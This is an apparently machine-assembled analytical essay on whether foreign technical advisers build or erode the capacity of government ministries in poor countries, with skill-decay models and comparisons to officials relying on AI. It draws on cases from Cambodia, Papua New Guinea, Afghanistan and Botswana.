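Businesses also buy advice, and their results are easier to measure. The Center for Global Development cites an experiment in which international consultants raised productivity at Indian textile firms by 17 percent. A study of 20 years of transactions between Belgian businesses found that hiring consultants raised output per worker by 4 percent. Training programmes for small businesses have typically increased sales and profits by 5 to 10 percent.

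These gains may not carry over to ministries. The owner of a textile mill can count metres of cloth and faulty pieces, and so soon learns whether the consultant's advice works. A finance minister may wait ten years to find out whether a mining tax clause was well drafted. The Center for Global Development points out that profit-making consultancies are tempted to cut costs where quality is hard to observe. It therefore recommends hiring people who care about the mission, for example from non-profit organisations or other civil services. The Belgian firms were also presumably spending their own money, which gave them a reason to dismiss bad consultants. Berg complained that governments receiving free experts had no such reason.

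Researchers have linked higher spending on management consultants in England's National Health Service to lower efficiency. Struggling hospitals may be more likely to hire consultants, so the link doesn't prove that the consultants did harm. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a public body will gain as much from consultants as a textile mill does.

### Why the two kinds of evidence seem to clash

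The economists mostly judged projects by whether output rose, and the critics by whether the skill remained afterward, so the same project can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose two tax offices each complete 1,000 audits a year, and each increases to 1,050 after getting an adviser. When the advisers leave, one office stays at 1,050 because its staff have learned to choose better cases. The other falls back to 1,000, or perhaps to 950 if its staff got out of practice while the adviser handled the difficult cases. An economist who measured output while the advisers were present would record a 5 percent gain in both offices, but a reviewer who visited three years later would find that only one had kept it.

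The critics' standard can also be too harsh. Browne asks whether aid has made itself redundant, a test that some useful advice would fail. Officials who have learned to audit shops may next want help auditing multinational companies, so a request for another adviser doesn't prove that they learned nothing from the last one. Firms and governments in rich countries keep hiring consultants too.

Gains from technical assistance can also be valuable but too small to see. The Center for Global Development gives the example of a 5 percent improvement in a ministry's productivity. If the ministry spends $100 million a year, this is worth about $5 million, far more than a full-time adviser and a few short-term consultants would cost. Yet nobody could observe it, because a ministry's output is hard to define and changes for many other reasons, such as an election or a new computer system.

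A gain from advisers would be hard to detect. Suppose researchers could measure output per employee perfectly, and about two thirds of otherwise similar ministries fell within 10 percent of the average. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent gain by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 63 ministries with advisers and 63 without, which is more than any country has. An evaluator who found no clear improvement in a single ministry would have learned very little about whether the adviser helped.

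The example explains why evaluators might miss a real benefit, but it doesn't show that there was one, because a gain too small to observe looks the same as no gain. The Center for Global Development adds that productivity growing by 5 percent a year would double in 14 years. This is correct, but it would require a new improvement every year. Even if it lasted, a single 5 percent gain from one adviser would still be only 5 percent after 14 years.

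The Center for Global Development surveyed education ministry officials in 35 countries that receive aid. On average, they were indifferent between a $33 million project and a $30 million project with a full-time adviser, which suggests that they valued the adviser highly, at about $3 million. But their answers don't show whether they valued advisers for teaching the staff or for doing the staff's work.

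### The record on task performance

Outside advice and training often help governments get more done. The best evidence is the Ghanaian trial, followed by the matched comparisons in Chile and Guatemala. The tax studies also suggest this but are much less reliable. The gains researchers could quantify were usually modest, but modest gains can easily cover the cost of an adviser.

*The IMF and Capacity Development* (2022), by the IMF's own Independent Evaluation Office, also found the IMF's technical assistance and training "broadly effective" between 2012 and 2020. This work takes up about a third of the IMF's administrative budget. The evaluation drew on case studies, earlier evaluations, the IMF's monitoring data, and the views of recipients and donors.

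Results were weaker where governments needed help most. In three case studies of fragile states, where conflict or weak institutions make it hard to govern, most of the help achieved little in the short term, though there were some major achievements considering the circumstances. In one of the three countries, the IMF provided more help than the government could absorb, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Summary of Key Findings*. Average results are therefore a poor guide to how well assistance works in the weakest ministries, which may have too few staff to act on advice.

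### The record on lasting capacity

There is much less evidence that skills remain after the help ends, largely because donors seldom look for it. The IMF's evaluators believe that its work has strengthened institutions and skills, but they also found that the IMF had neither tried to measure progress in the capacity of the organisations it helped nor systematically assessed longer-term effects. Interpeace found that donors in general rarely set any target for capacity. An adviser hired to produce a new tax law has much more reason to write it than to spend an extra six months teaching someone else to do so.

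Some recipients told the IMF's evaluators that they wanted more support after a project formally finished. They may have been using what they had learned well and wanted to go further, or been unable to manage alone. The evaluators acknowledge that balancing hands-on support against self-reliance is difficult, and they want the IMF to study the question more systematically.

Technical assistance did leave some skills behind, and the UNDP studies suggest that education was one of the more durable investments. In Uganda, scholarships and support for universities helped train professionals, many of whom went on to lead government bodies, businesses and universities. In the Kyrgyz Republic, which became independent in 1991, assistance helped set up the institutions of a market economy and train people to run them. These judgements come from interviews, without a comparison group, and some of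 the people would have succeeded anyway.

A country can also gain skilled people without its ministries gaining much. Some of Uganda's graduates were working in business, where they added to domestic expertise but not to the government's ability to prepare its budget. Donors sometimes overlooked the skilled people already in government. The Ugandan team found that donors were still sending inadequately qualified foreign consultants, even though earlier projects had trained senior civil servants. The number of foreign experts is therefore a poor measure of what local staff can do, because donors may send experts whether or not a ministry needs them.

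The Ghanaian trial comes closest to measuring lasting capacity directly. The researchers checked the course's effects long after it ended, so the officials must have been doing better work by themselves. This shows that a short, cheap course can improve officials' work for at least six months and possibly for eighteen. However, the course could only work by changing what officials did, because no trainer stayed to do their jobs for them, as an embedded adviser might have.

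## How can outside expertise weaken a ministry, and does AI work the same way?

Outside experts can weaken a ministry in five ways. Its staff lose practice, donors hire away its best people, the advice follows the supplier's agenda, the ministry copies the appearance of a good institution without doing the work of one, and leaders stop funding posts that outsiders fill. AI removes most of the competition for staff. Suppliers still influence the advice, though in a different way, and AI could easily make the other three problems worse. The evidence on human experts is direct, although much of it comes from interviews and surveys. Nearly all the claims about AI here are inferred from that evidence, from theory or from the experience of private firms.

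### Cambodia in the 1990s

In 1996, aid to Cambodia equaled 157 percent of its government's revenue, one of the highest ratios in the world, so the side effects of outside help were unusually easy to see. Godfrey, Chan and colleagues (2000), working at a research institute in Phnom Penh, studied these effects in *Technical Assistance and Capacity Development in an Aid-dependent Economy*. They interviewed people at 32 donor agencies, 11 senior officials, and advisers and Cambodian staff on 50 projects. They also traced 49 people who had been counterparts to foreign advisers in the agriculture ministry.

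Technical assistance to Cambodia cost $231 million in 1998, more than the government raised in taxes. Godfrey and colleagues asked whether it was equipping Cambodians to do the work themselves. They accepted that this was not its only purpose, since an adviser who briefs the finance minister directly may improve policy sooner than one who trains staff to do the briefing. But they argued that the benefits would not last without local capacity.

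Most Cambodian counterparts acquired management skills, and many acquired other professional skills. They rated on-the-job training particularly highly. But the government as an institution gained much less. The study had no comparison group, and Cambodia was recovering from war, so its ministries might have struggled even without advisers.

### Staff lose practice

Cambodian ministries often asked foreign experts to write letters, speeches and reports instead of teaching counterparts to write them. Low pay was one reason. Government salaries averaged about $15 a month, so many officials had second jobs and were absent when projects needed them. Senior officials under pressure turned to the foreigners because they were available. This capacity substitution may have weakened the ministries, but it was also partly a result of their weakness.

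Advisers may also have little reason to teach. Whaites (2025), in *Understanding and Using Smart Technical Assistance*, a guide for Britain's foreign ministry, gives the example of an outside economist who drafts a country's investment strategy instead of helping officials draft it themselves. Critics argue that advisers who pass on their skills put themselves out of work.

The Center for Global Development's survey covered more than 900 officials in the Central African Republic, Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria in 2019 and 2020. In Ethiopia, about one in four government units used external experts always or most of the time, even for routine work. Across the four countries, only one in ten officials said their own government could do none of the experts' work, while nearly half thought it could do much of that work.

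The answers varied greatly by country. Over 50 percent of officials in Nigeria, Ghana and Ethiopia thought their own side could do most of the work, compared with under 9 percent in the Central African Republic. If the officials were right, experts in the three larger countries were often depriving capable staff of practice. This was less of a problem in the Central African Republic because local staff could do less of the work themselves.

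But perceptions are weak evidence of ability. An official may look at a consultant's finished revenue model and think it was easy to build, just as the trainees at the IMF's mining workshop did far better at recognising correct answers than at calculating them. The Center for Global Development acknowledges that some officials may not have understood what the consultants did, or may have been protecting their turf. Others may have had the skill but not the time. Whaites warns of the opposite bias, in which officials who have come to depend on an adviser may exaggerate the benefits to keep the help.

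A survey taken at one time can't establish cause and effect, even if the answers are accurate. Officials in the Central African Republic might need experts because they have few skills, but they might also have few skills partly because experts have long done the work.

### How quickly could skill fade?

A simple equation shows what would have to be true for outside help to do harm. The numbers are invented for illustration:

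Next year's skill = (1 − *d*) × skill + *l* × (1 − *a*) + *m* × *a*

An office loses a share *d* of its skill each year as staff forget what they know or leave. The outsider does a share *a* of the work. Staff gain *l* points of skill a year if they do all the work themselves, and *m* points if the outsider does all of it while they watch, ask questions and check.

Suppose staff lose 10 percent of their skill each year (*d* = 0.1) and gain 10 points a year from practice if they do all the work themselves (*l* = 10). Their skill then settles at 100, where yearly losses equal gains. If an outsider does 80 percent of the work and teaches little (*m* = 2), staff gain 2 points a year from their own work and 1.6 from the outsider. This total of 3.6 points sustains a skill of only 36.

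| Outsider's share of the work | Learning from the outsider (*m*) | Skill after five years, starting at 100 | Skill after five years, starting at 20 | Where skill settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| 80% | 2 | 74 | 27 | 36 |
| 80% | 9 | 97 | 49 | 92 |
| 80% | 12 | 107 | 59 | 116 |

Skill falls and returns slowly. If the outsider left an office whose skill had settled at 36, staff would have to do all the work themselves for about 6.6 years to close half the gap to 100.

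The harm is harder to notice in a weak office because the office still improves. With an outsider who does most of the work and teaches little, an office that starts at 20 points reaches 27 in five years. An evaluator would record an improvement of about a third and might praise the adviser, but the office would have reached 53 by doing the work itself.

Outside help can also raise skill. If staff learn more from the outsider than from practice (*m* above *l*), they end up more skilled than if they had worked alone, as in the table's last row. A good tax economist might well teach them that much in an office where staff had been repeating the same mistakes for years. The effect on skill depends on how much staff learn while the outsider works, as well as how much of the work the outsider does.

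The equation favors practice by assuming that staff can do the whole job unaided and learn from it. That is doubtful if nobody in the office has ever valued a mine. Staff may do the work badly without finding out, or not do it at all.

This model also assumes that the outsider's share of the work is fixed, but people who find that AI does a task better than they do will probably hand over more of it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this feedback. If the share is fixed, skill settles at one level, as in the model above. If users adjust their reliance to the results they see, some keep practising, overtake the AI and rely on it less. Others hand over more work, get less practice and fall further behind, until they delegate everything.

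Two users with nearly the same skill can end up at opposite extremes. Beginners are most at risk, since even modest delegation can set off a decline in their skill. More capable AI puts more users into this decline and makes delegation look beneficial for longer. The model is meant to describe possible patterns and has not been fitted to real workers. Its main version assumes that users learn nothing from delegated work.

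Findings in this literature depend heavily on such assumptions. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds that more AI assistance lowers long-run skill, but it treats AI and effort as perfect substitutes, so assistance automatically means less practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) allows workers to learn by staying engaged with a task, most of all when the AI is moderately reliable. By its formula, workers learn only about a fifth as much from a system that works 95 percent of the time as from one that works half the time. If this is realistic, users could learn less from better AI simply because they seldom need to step in.

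AI therefore has the same problem of lost practice and probably makes it worse. Local staff in Zimbabwe had to cope alone between the IMF experts' short visits, whereas an AI system is available every day and can do part of nearly every task. In the example, when the outsider does all the work, skill settles at 20 if the outsider teaches little, but would rise to 120 if staff learned 12 points a year from the outsider. The benefit of AI that teaches well could therefore be as large as the harm from AI that teaches badly. Experiments discussed later estimate how much people learn with AI.

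### Donors hire away the best staff

In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a financial assistant could earn $87 a month in the government or $709 at a European non-governmental organisation (NGO). Low-skilled United Nations staff, such as janitors, earned $1,164. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) reports these figures and quotes Ashraf Ghani's complaint that within six months of becoming Afghanistan's finance minister, "my best people had been stolen by international aid organizations".

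The three economists tested whether this kind of hiring damages public services. A large health NGO had entered a random selection of poor Ugandan villages. It paid its part-time health workers, while the government's were volunteers. In villages that already had a government health worker, the NGO hired that person about half the time, and households' overall access to care fell. In villages that had none, care improved, but schools closed more often, apparently because the NGO had given teachers part-time work.

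The published version, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (2025), emphasises that the damage depended on scarcity. Where skilled people were relatively plentiful, the NGO hired someone else and added to the government's service. Village health volunteers are very different from tax economists, so this is indirect evidence about ministries, but a country with few tax economists has the same kind of scarcity that made the hiring harmful.

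Donors can also take up the time of staff who stay in the ministry. *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats* (Terry 2026), a CDDRL brief, describes a study in which Maria Nagawa, a researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 64 Ugandan officials and surveyed 559 more. Nearly 70 percent of those surveyed had worked on aid projects. Asked to choose between hypothetical projects, officials were 28 percentage points more likely to pick one that paid an extra $10,000 a year in allowances. Officials who got the project they preferred put more effort into it and spent less time on their normal duties. Nearly half said that aid projects increased inequality among colleagues.

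Cambodia had both problems. Donors topped up their counterparts' salaries, which annoyed colleagues who received less or nothing. An agricultural college tried to pool the top-ups and share them among all staff, but some donors insisted on paying their own counterparts directly, at a higher rate. Most of the former counterparts whom Godfrey and colleagues traced had left the government or worked there only part-time. The researchers point out that Cambodia still benefited from their skills, but donors had presumably not meant to train officials for other employers.

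Having many donors may make this competition worse. *Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients* found that, between 1982 and 2001, the quality of government administration declined more where aid came from many donors, each with a small share. Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa report in *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness* that research has found few such harms overall. The exception is countries without adequate administrative capacity, which most need outside expertise.

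AI removes most of this problem. A ministry can use a language model without losing an economist to the company that built it, and using the model doesn't involve allowances that would tempt officials away from work on the budget. In the equation, the yearly loss includes departures. If hiring by donors doubled that loss to 20 percent, an office doing all its own work would settle at 50 instead of 100, so avoiding that increase would be a large benefit.

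Some competition for staff would remain. Officials who learn to build services with AI become more attractive to private firms, and donors could hire the government's few AI specialists to run their own AI projects. The benefit also depends on AI replacing some donor-funded jobs. If a ministry gets a chatbot but donor projects continue as before, the salary gaps will remain.

### Advice follows the supplier's agenda

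Donors identified and designed most of the Cambodian projects. The government had some part in daily operations but usually had no say in choosing the foreign advisers or controlling the money. Some donors concealed what advisers earned, so officials couldn't judge whether they were worth the cost. Managers of the National Institute of Management believed that conflicts with a donor had forced them to split the institute in two.

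Advisers told Godfrey and colleagues that there were too many donor projects, which overlapped and had conflicting aims. Ugandan officials told Nagawa that donors' priorities often took precedence, which made it harder to pursue policies suited to local conditions.

Money gives donors much of this influence. In Nagawa's survey, financial rewards made officials willing to work harder on a project, while having a say in its priorities did not, even though they liked having one. An adviser with a budget can therefore redirect a ministry without persuading anyone that the donor's priorities are right.

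An official who uses a chatbot can choose the question, which gives them more independence. In the mining case, the official could ask for arguments against the company's tax holiday, then against the IMF's advice, without either organisation's approval. Getting a second opinion from another AI model is also much easier than getting one from another resident adviser.

An AI model's developer has already made choices about what the model learned and how it should respond. Officials can usually find out who employs a human adviser and read the adviser's terms of reference, but they can't inspect a model's training in the same way. If many ministries use one model, they may all receive the same mistaken assumption about, say, how mining companies respond to taxes, whereas ten human advisers would be more likely to disagree.

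AI therefore poses the same problem in a different form. The developer probably has less influence than a donor over what a ministry works on, but more over how its officials think about a question. Both kinds of influence are present when AI comes with funding, as in Anthropic's education programme in Rwanda.

### Ministries adopt the look without the function

Outside experts often recommend what has worked elsewhere. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes how this can go wrong through "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation copies the outward forms of successful institutions to hide its failure to perform. It may adopt a modern budget law, for example, without controlling what ministries spend. Donors reward the law because they can see it, so the organisation can keep its funding and reputation without improving.

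In the Solomon Islands, an international mission to restore security and justice built a modern jail and courthouse, each costing millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Magistrates rarely visited, and officials got their pay only when money was available.

Mozambique is a less extreme example. After reforms to its financial management, it scored higher on a donor-designed assessment than all other African countries except South Africa and Mauritius. It had excellent budget documents and a state-of-the-art information system. But its average grade was a B for laws and procedures and a C for putting them into practice. Officials in the spending ministries said that nobody had asked them what system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they didn't have.

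Pritchett and colleagues also warn against premature load bearing, their term for giving new organisations overly complex tasks too soon. When such an organisation fails, its staff may have learned mainly that the new rules don't work, and the reform loses political support.

AI could make both problems worse because it can produce convincing documents quickly and at little cost. A ministry with three procurement officers could produce a 200-clause procurement law in a day, modelled on the best foreign examples, without becoming any more able to enforce it. Consultants' fees used to limit how many such documents a ministry could afford. Checklists could encourage ministries to produce more of them. An official filling in the OECD toolkit's questionnaire could use a good language model to move many answers to "in place" over a weekend.

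AI systems can also be built for show. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes assessments of AI systems in the Global South. Many of these systems had been built mainly to demonstrate the technology. In several cases, the most important problem was that institutions had neither the staff nor the mandate to act on the model's results. A system that predicts landslides, for example, can save lives only if someone warns the village and helps people leave. This is direct evidence about AI in poorer countries, but it concerns systems for particular services, not policy advice.

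The same technology could help officials recognize imitation. They could ask a language model to shorten the procurement law to what three people can enforce, or to compare the published rules with a year of actual payments. Donors may also stop treating a polished strategy as a sign of progress once everyone knows a machine can write one overnight. But that depends on donors and ministers wanting to know what works, because AI will also produce more convincing imitations for those who are content with appearances.

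### Leaders stop funding posts that outsiders fill

In Cambodia in 1997, technical assistance related to the rural development ministry was worth 66 times the ministry's own current budget. It was worth four times the current budget for the justice ministry and 1.7 times for health. Defence, the interior ministry and the Council of Ministers received 58 percent of the government's current spending but only 2 percent of technical assistance.

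The obvious explanation is that leaders left rural development and health to donors and spent the government's own money on security. Godfrey and colleagues consider this plausible but point out that this division of spending may have had historical causes, and the government would not have paid for many of the donors' projects anyway. Some interviewees also thought salary top-ups reduced the pressure to raise taxes and pay officials properly, because the most influential officials were already receiving extra money. The researchers call this plausible but untested.

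*Aid Effectiveness in Cambodia* (Ek and Sok, 2008) found that technical cooperation still made up about half of official aid between 1998 and 2006. Donors had set up around 100 project units in parallel with the government's own structures, and critics said that technical cooperation did more to substitute for government capacity than to build it.

Some evidence from private firms suggests that AI reduces demand for junior staff. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, cites American payroll data on workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. By June 2026, their employment was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same jobs had no comparable gap, and the change came mainly from reduced hiring. The cause is still disputed, and the OECD thinks language models play a limited part in young people's difficulty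 finding work.

A finance ministry that hired fewer junior analysts would save money now and have fewer senior ones in ten years. Leaders may find this attractive even if they understand the consequences. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who weighs immediate productivity against the erosion of a worker's skill. A decision-maker with a short horizon gives the later loss too little weight. In the example above, an office that began with a skill of 100 and let a poor teacher do most of its work would still have a skill of 83 after three years. A minister who left then could claim success and leave the decline to a successor.

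AI probably makes this mechanism worse. A donor's project usually has an end date, which raises the question of who will take over, but an AI subscription renews each year, so nobody has to plan a handover. However, leaving a post empty saves less in a poor country than in the United States, because officials earn so little. The loss is also easier to prevent than most of the others, since a government that understands the risk can keep hiring and training analysts.

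### The case for AI as the better adviser

AI also avoids several faults of human technical assistance, starting with cost. At $200,000 a year, a hypothetical foreign adviser would cost as much as about 190 Congolese officials earning $87 a month. If AI could do part of the adviser's job, a donor could use the savings to raise officials' salaries, which Godfrey and colleagues considered the most urgent reform in Cambodia, though it might instead keep the money.

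An official can also ask AI what a discount rate is for the fifth time without embarrassment. This could matter a great deal in ministries like those in Ghana, where junior staff feel unable to raise ideas with their superiors. Zimbabwe's mining group had to wait for the experts' next visit to get help, but an official with AI can get an explanation while working on a real tax proposal and use it the same afternoon.

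A human adviser usually works closely with a few people, and if the main counterpart leaves, the ministry loses much of the benefit. An AI system can coach everyone in the office at once, including new replacements. It also has no career that depends on keeping staff ignorant, although a company that charges for usage has some interest in staff continuing to use it.

These arguments are strong for AI as a source of explanations but weaker for AI as a way to change how a ministry works. Whaites describes a team of advisers in Africa that helped reform farm subsidies. The team worked out who needed to hear which message and when, filled gaps in what the government and donors knew, and built a coalition for the reform. A language model can suggest a plan for this work, but officials would still have to win people's trust and carry it out. As Whaites points out, a finance ministry official may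 know exactly which tax reform is needed and still be unable to overcome powerful opponents.

AI's teaching advantages also depend on officials using it to learn. In the equation, a patient, always available tutor could raise learning from the outsider above learning from practice. But officials can skip the explanation and take the finished memo, as most people probably would at the end of a workday. A human adviser with a training contract might refuse to write the memo for them.

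### It takes knowledge to use knowledge

How much a ministry gains from any adviser also depends on what its staff already know. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm needs related knowledge to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it, an ability they called absorptive capacity. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than those who did not, partly because they understood the concepts behind it.

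People have to practise on many related problems before they can apply what they have learned to new ones, so a ministry that hands over its routine work may also lose some of its ability to learn from the next adviser. Cohen and Levinthal add that a firm that neglects a field early on may be unable to build expertise in it later, because it can no longer tell which new ideas are valuable.

This changes the skill equation, in which the outsider taught every office equally well. Suppose instead that staff learn 0.09 points a year from the outsider for each point of skill they already have. An office with a skill of 100 would learn at a rate of 9, and one with a skill of 20 at only 1.8. If the outsider did 80 percent of the work in both, the strong office would still be at 93 after ten years, while the weak one would have reached only 33. The weak office could have reached 72 by doing all the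 work itself, if it was able to do the work at all.

That condition matters in places like the Central African Republic, where few officials thought they could replace the experts. A ministry's lack of knowledge may both create its need for help and limit how much it gains from that help.

One well-trained official can't solve this alone. Cohen and Levinthal found that firms often rely on a "gatekeeper", who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. But the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. A finance ministry with one expert AI user and twelve officials who can't read a cash-flow table would still struggle to defend its decision on the mine. *Who Can Change Course?*, a 2026 review of national AI strategies, similarly argues that owning AI models and computers gives a state only part of what it needs, because its institutions must also retain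 and share knowledge.

AI may reduce how much a beginner needs to know. An official who doesn't understand a consultant's spreadsheet can ask a language model to explain each line, starting with what a royalty is. A textbook or a two-week workshop can't adapt as easily. But the official must still know enough to ask about what is missing. Someone who has never heard of companies selling ore cheaply to their own affiliates may accept a revenue forecast that ignores it. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that in uncertain cases that require judgement, the user's own expertise largely determines whether AI helps. Officials will probably get more warnings about such omissions from better models without having to ask, but they will still have to decide whether the mining company's answer is believable.

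## What happened when foreign advisers left?

A ministry finds out how much it depends on outside experts when they leave. Papua New Guinea ended some advisers' posts with five months' notice, Afghanistan lost most of its donors' support when its government fell, and Botswana replaced expatriates one by one over many years. Rwanda put its own government in charge of its advisers, but how they left is less clear. In Afghanistan, which has the fullest record, routine work survived better than work that needed senior judgement. All four cases involved human advisers, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

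### Papua New Guinea

Australia governed Papua New Guinea until 1975 and is still its largest donor. In 2010 it was paying for about 360 foreign advisers there, according to Devpolicy's *Aid advisers in Papua New Guinea* (2017), and technical assistance took up 62 percent of its aid to the country. Most advisers worked for commercial contractors. A smaller group were senior Australian civil servants posted for two or three years under a programme called Strongim Gavman ("strengthen government").

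*Mid-Term Review of Strongim Gavman Program* (Callan and Saneto, 2012) found that these civil servants had helped the treasury set its budget rules, design a sovereign wealth fund and judge the risks in investors' requests for concessions, much as in the mining case. Others helped the auditor-general clear a backlog of audits. Australian prosecutors argued cases in court themselves while mentoring local lawyers. The programme's budget was A$138.6 million over four years, or roughly A$700,000 to A$800,000 a year for each adviser.

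The reviewers thought the agencies were performing better but had made mixed progress in building their own capacity. Between 20 and 40 percent of the agencies' approved posts were vacant, and advisers sometimes finished tasks because their counterparts had not come to work. Customs, immigration, tax and transport safety officials expected to start reducing the number of advisers within two or three years. Reductions in economic policy, public finance and prosecutions would take much longer. This evidence came mostly from interviews and the programme's own monitoring, so it is more reliable about what advisers did than about what staff could have done alone.

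On 30 July 2015 Papua New Guinea's prime minister, Peter O'Neill, told parliament that foreign advisers were "making our nationals quite lazy". He said that officials could not take ownership of decisions and that the advice was sometimes against the national interest. The contracts of all foreign consultants and advisers would end on 31 December. His complaint about ownership matches the reviewers' worry that agencies could come to rely on advisers too much. But with up to 40 percent of posts empty, many advisers must have been covering for missing staff, and ending their contracts would not fill those posts.

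News reports differed on how many Australians left. RNZ's *PNG ousts foreign advisors* (2016) reported about 33 terminated advisers and quoted John Kali, head of the personnel department, as saying that all seconded foreign advisers had finished. Two days later, Cook Islands News' *Foreign advisors sent packing* (2016) carried an Australian broadcaster's report that 15 positions had ended and 18 civil servants remained.

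The lower figure, 15, is correct. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), which ran the aid programme, confirmed it at the time and again in its *Aid Program Performance Report 2015-16 Papua New Guinea* (2016). RNZ's own article also gave 15 as the number of Australian civil servants whose contracts had ended. The posts were in the departments of finance, transport, treasury, and justice. The figure of 33 was the size of the whole Strongim Gavman team in 2015. By the ministry's September 2016 report, 17 were still at work.

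More than 100 advisers employed by contractors also stayed, so the government removed at most about 11 percent of the two groups combined. In 2010 the two countries had agreed to cut 181 adviser posts, twelve times as many, with much less publicity.

The 2015 cuts did not match the agencies' readiness to work without advisers. The treasury and finance departments lost advisers, although the reviewers had expected economic policy and public finance to need support the longest. The government let one treasury adviser stay to help prepare for the 2018 Asia-Pacific summit, which it was due to host. This suggests that the government doubted it could replace the adviser in time for the summit.

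There is little evidence of what stopped working after the advisers left. In its sections on governance and on law and justice, DFAT named no function that failed because they had gone. It rated progress in both areas as somewhat less than expected, the same as the year before. But it acknowledged that local agencies had not yet supplied the data needed to measure many of its law and justice targets, so a moderate decline could easily have gone unrecorded.

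Some help continued by other routes. The Australian attorney-general's department supported 11 advisers in law and justice agencies in 2015, and five of them stayed on in the public prosecutor's office. In March 2016, Papua New Guinea's statistics office released economic estimates for 2006 to 2013 with help from its Australian counterpart, under a partnership. The release is therefore weak evidence of whether the statisticians could have managed alone.

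The national budget was also under strain. Commodity prices had fallen, growth was expected to drop from 11.8 percent in 2015 to 2.2 percent in 2016, and the government was cutting core services. If the treasury's work got worse in 2016, the advisers' departure would be only one of several possible causes.

O'Neill's motives are also in dispute. Paul Barker, who headed a local policy institute, saw some merit in the change but told the Australian broadcaster that many institutions were working very poorly and needed support badly. He also worried that some people in government did not want too much accountability. Removing the advisers who check a ministry's spending may make it look more independent but also make it easier to misuse.

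The longer-lasting change was in who controlled the advisers. Previously, an adviser employed by a contractor had no legal relationship with the head of the agency where they worked. The Papua New Guinea government's *Notice of the Making of Regulations* (2015) announced new rules from January 2016. A simpler version followed that September, according to the PNG Department of Personnel Management's *Non-Citizen Technical Advisers*. Under the revised rules, advisers sign an agreement that makes them accountable to the agency head and requires them to develop their counterparts' skills. Employees of foreign governments can come only for short periods, through partnerships between agencies.

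The rules also openly recognise that some advisers do the work of regular staff, which Berg wanted donors to admit in the 1990s. The Devpolicy article considers the rules only a partial solution. Two of its three authors had helped develop them, so they knew the rules well but were not neutral. The 2015 notice also included a regulation for local advisers. A new version took effect in 2018, and the PNG Department of Personnel Management's *Citizens Technical Advisors* encourages donors to consider qualified citizens before foreigners.

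### Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, many of the "outsiders" were Afghans. In the ministries, donors hired some as technical advisers and topped up the government salaries of others. People called them the "second civil service". The fullest record of them comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American watchdog.

According to SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Mitigate Inconsistencies in and Lack of Safeguards* (2010), the finance ministry estimated that 17 donors were spending $45 million a year on more than 6,600 Afghan government employees and technical advisers. Neither the government nor the donors knew the true total. The United Nations Development Programme alone had left out almost 1,000 advisers.

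These employees did much of the government's most skilled work. In the finance ministry's budget department, 70 of the 105 staff were advisers paid by the UN agency. An official from Britain's aid ministry credited donor-paid staff with the finance ministry's good results in a risk assessment, and warned that the finance ministry's capacity would be severely weakened if donors stopped paying. A World Bank official said the regular civil servants were largely marginalised.

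The government could not afford to take over the salaries. Ordinary civil servants earned between $100 and $650 a month, while one of the UN agency's pay scales ran from $832 to $6,500. Some government employees received supplements worth 20 times their official pay. The gap also made it harder for ministries to recruit people on normal salaries.

An early warning came in 2010 at the government's anti-corruption office, where ten advisers paid by the American aid agency, USAID, were acting as heads of departments. Six of them left soon after USAID announced that it would stop funding salaries there. The office had depended on outside money to keep their skills.

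SIGAR recommended in 2010 that donors and the Afghan government agree on rules for the government to take over responsibility for donor-paid posts. Nearly seven years later, SIGAR's *Salary Support* (2017) found that American agencies had still not fully acted on this recommendation. Afghan officials also had reason to doubt that they needed to prepare. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) concluded that, after years of contradictory signals, the government never believed the United States would leave.

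The Afghan government fell on 15 August 2021. Donor grants had equalled about 52 percent of its spending in 2020, or close to 80 percent counting money that donors spent directly. The Taliban closed some ministries and put loyalists in charge of others. Many experienced officials had fled or gone into hiding, and new restrictions kept women from returning to work. Some junior staff moved up into jobs beyond their competence.

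Nevertheless, the ministries of finance, health, economy and education and the central bank continued to perform some basic functions. The Taliban kept most lower-ranking civil servants. According to Khalid Payenda, a former acting finance minister, the new finance ministry prepared a quarterly budget and collected revenue using the accounting, customs, budgeting and tax systems that donors had helped to build.

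Tax collection at the border may even have improved. Fieldwork cited by SIGAR suggested that the Taliban had begun to enforce customs rules that the previous government routinely ignored, and had broken up a system in which powerful people took hundreds of millions of dollars a year in bribes. Here the old government had lacked the will or the power to apply technical knowledge more than the knowledge itself, so more advisers might have made little difference.

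In March 2022 the Taliban also started building a canal to irrigate 500,000 hectares, a project planned under the old government. Ikram Afzali, of the anti-corruption group Integrity Watch Afghanistan, called this a "huge example" of the capacity that remained, and thought the Taliban would otherwise have needed five to ten years to develop such a project. But starting to build a canal that others have designed is easier than designing a new one, and ministries can carry out old plans for some time before anyone notices that they have stopped producing new ones.

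SIGAR's evidence covers only about the first year, and it describes which functions continued more than how well they worked. A former interior minister said that the Taliban government was running on "inertia". The effort to build a stable, democratic government had clearly failed, but that failure doesn't show whether an accounts clerk could still use the payment system. Earlier judgements had also been unreliable. American agencies listed public finance among their successes in 2013, but Afghanistan needed a bailout a year later.

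### Botswana

When Botswana became independent in 1966, it had only a few dozen university graduates. Its first president, Seretse Khama, resisted pressure to replace expatriates before qualified citizens were available, so foreigners held senior posts, including in economic management, for well over a decade. Many worked as officers of the Botswana government and answered to its ministers, unlike consultants who answer to a donor.

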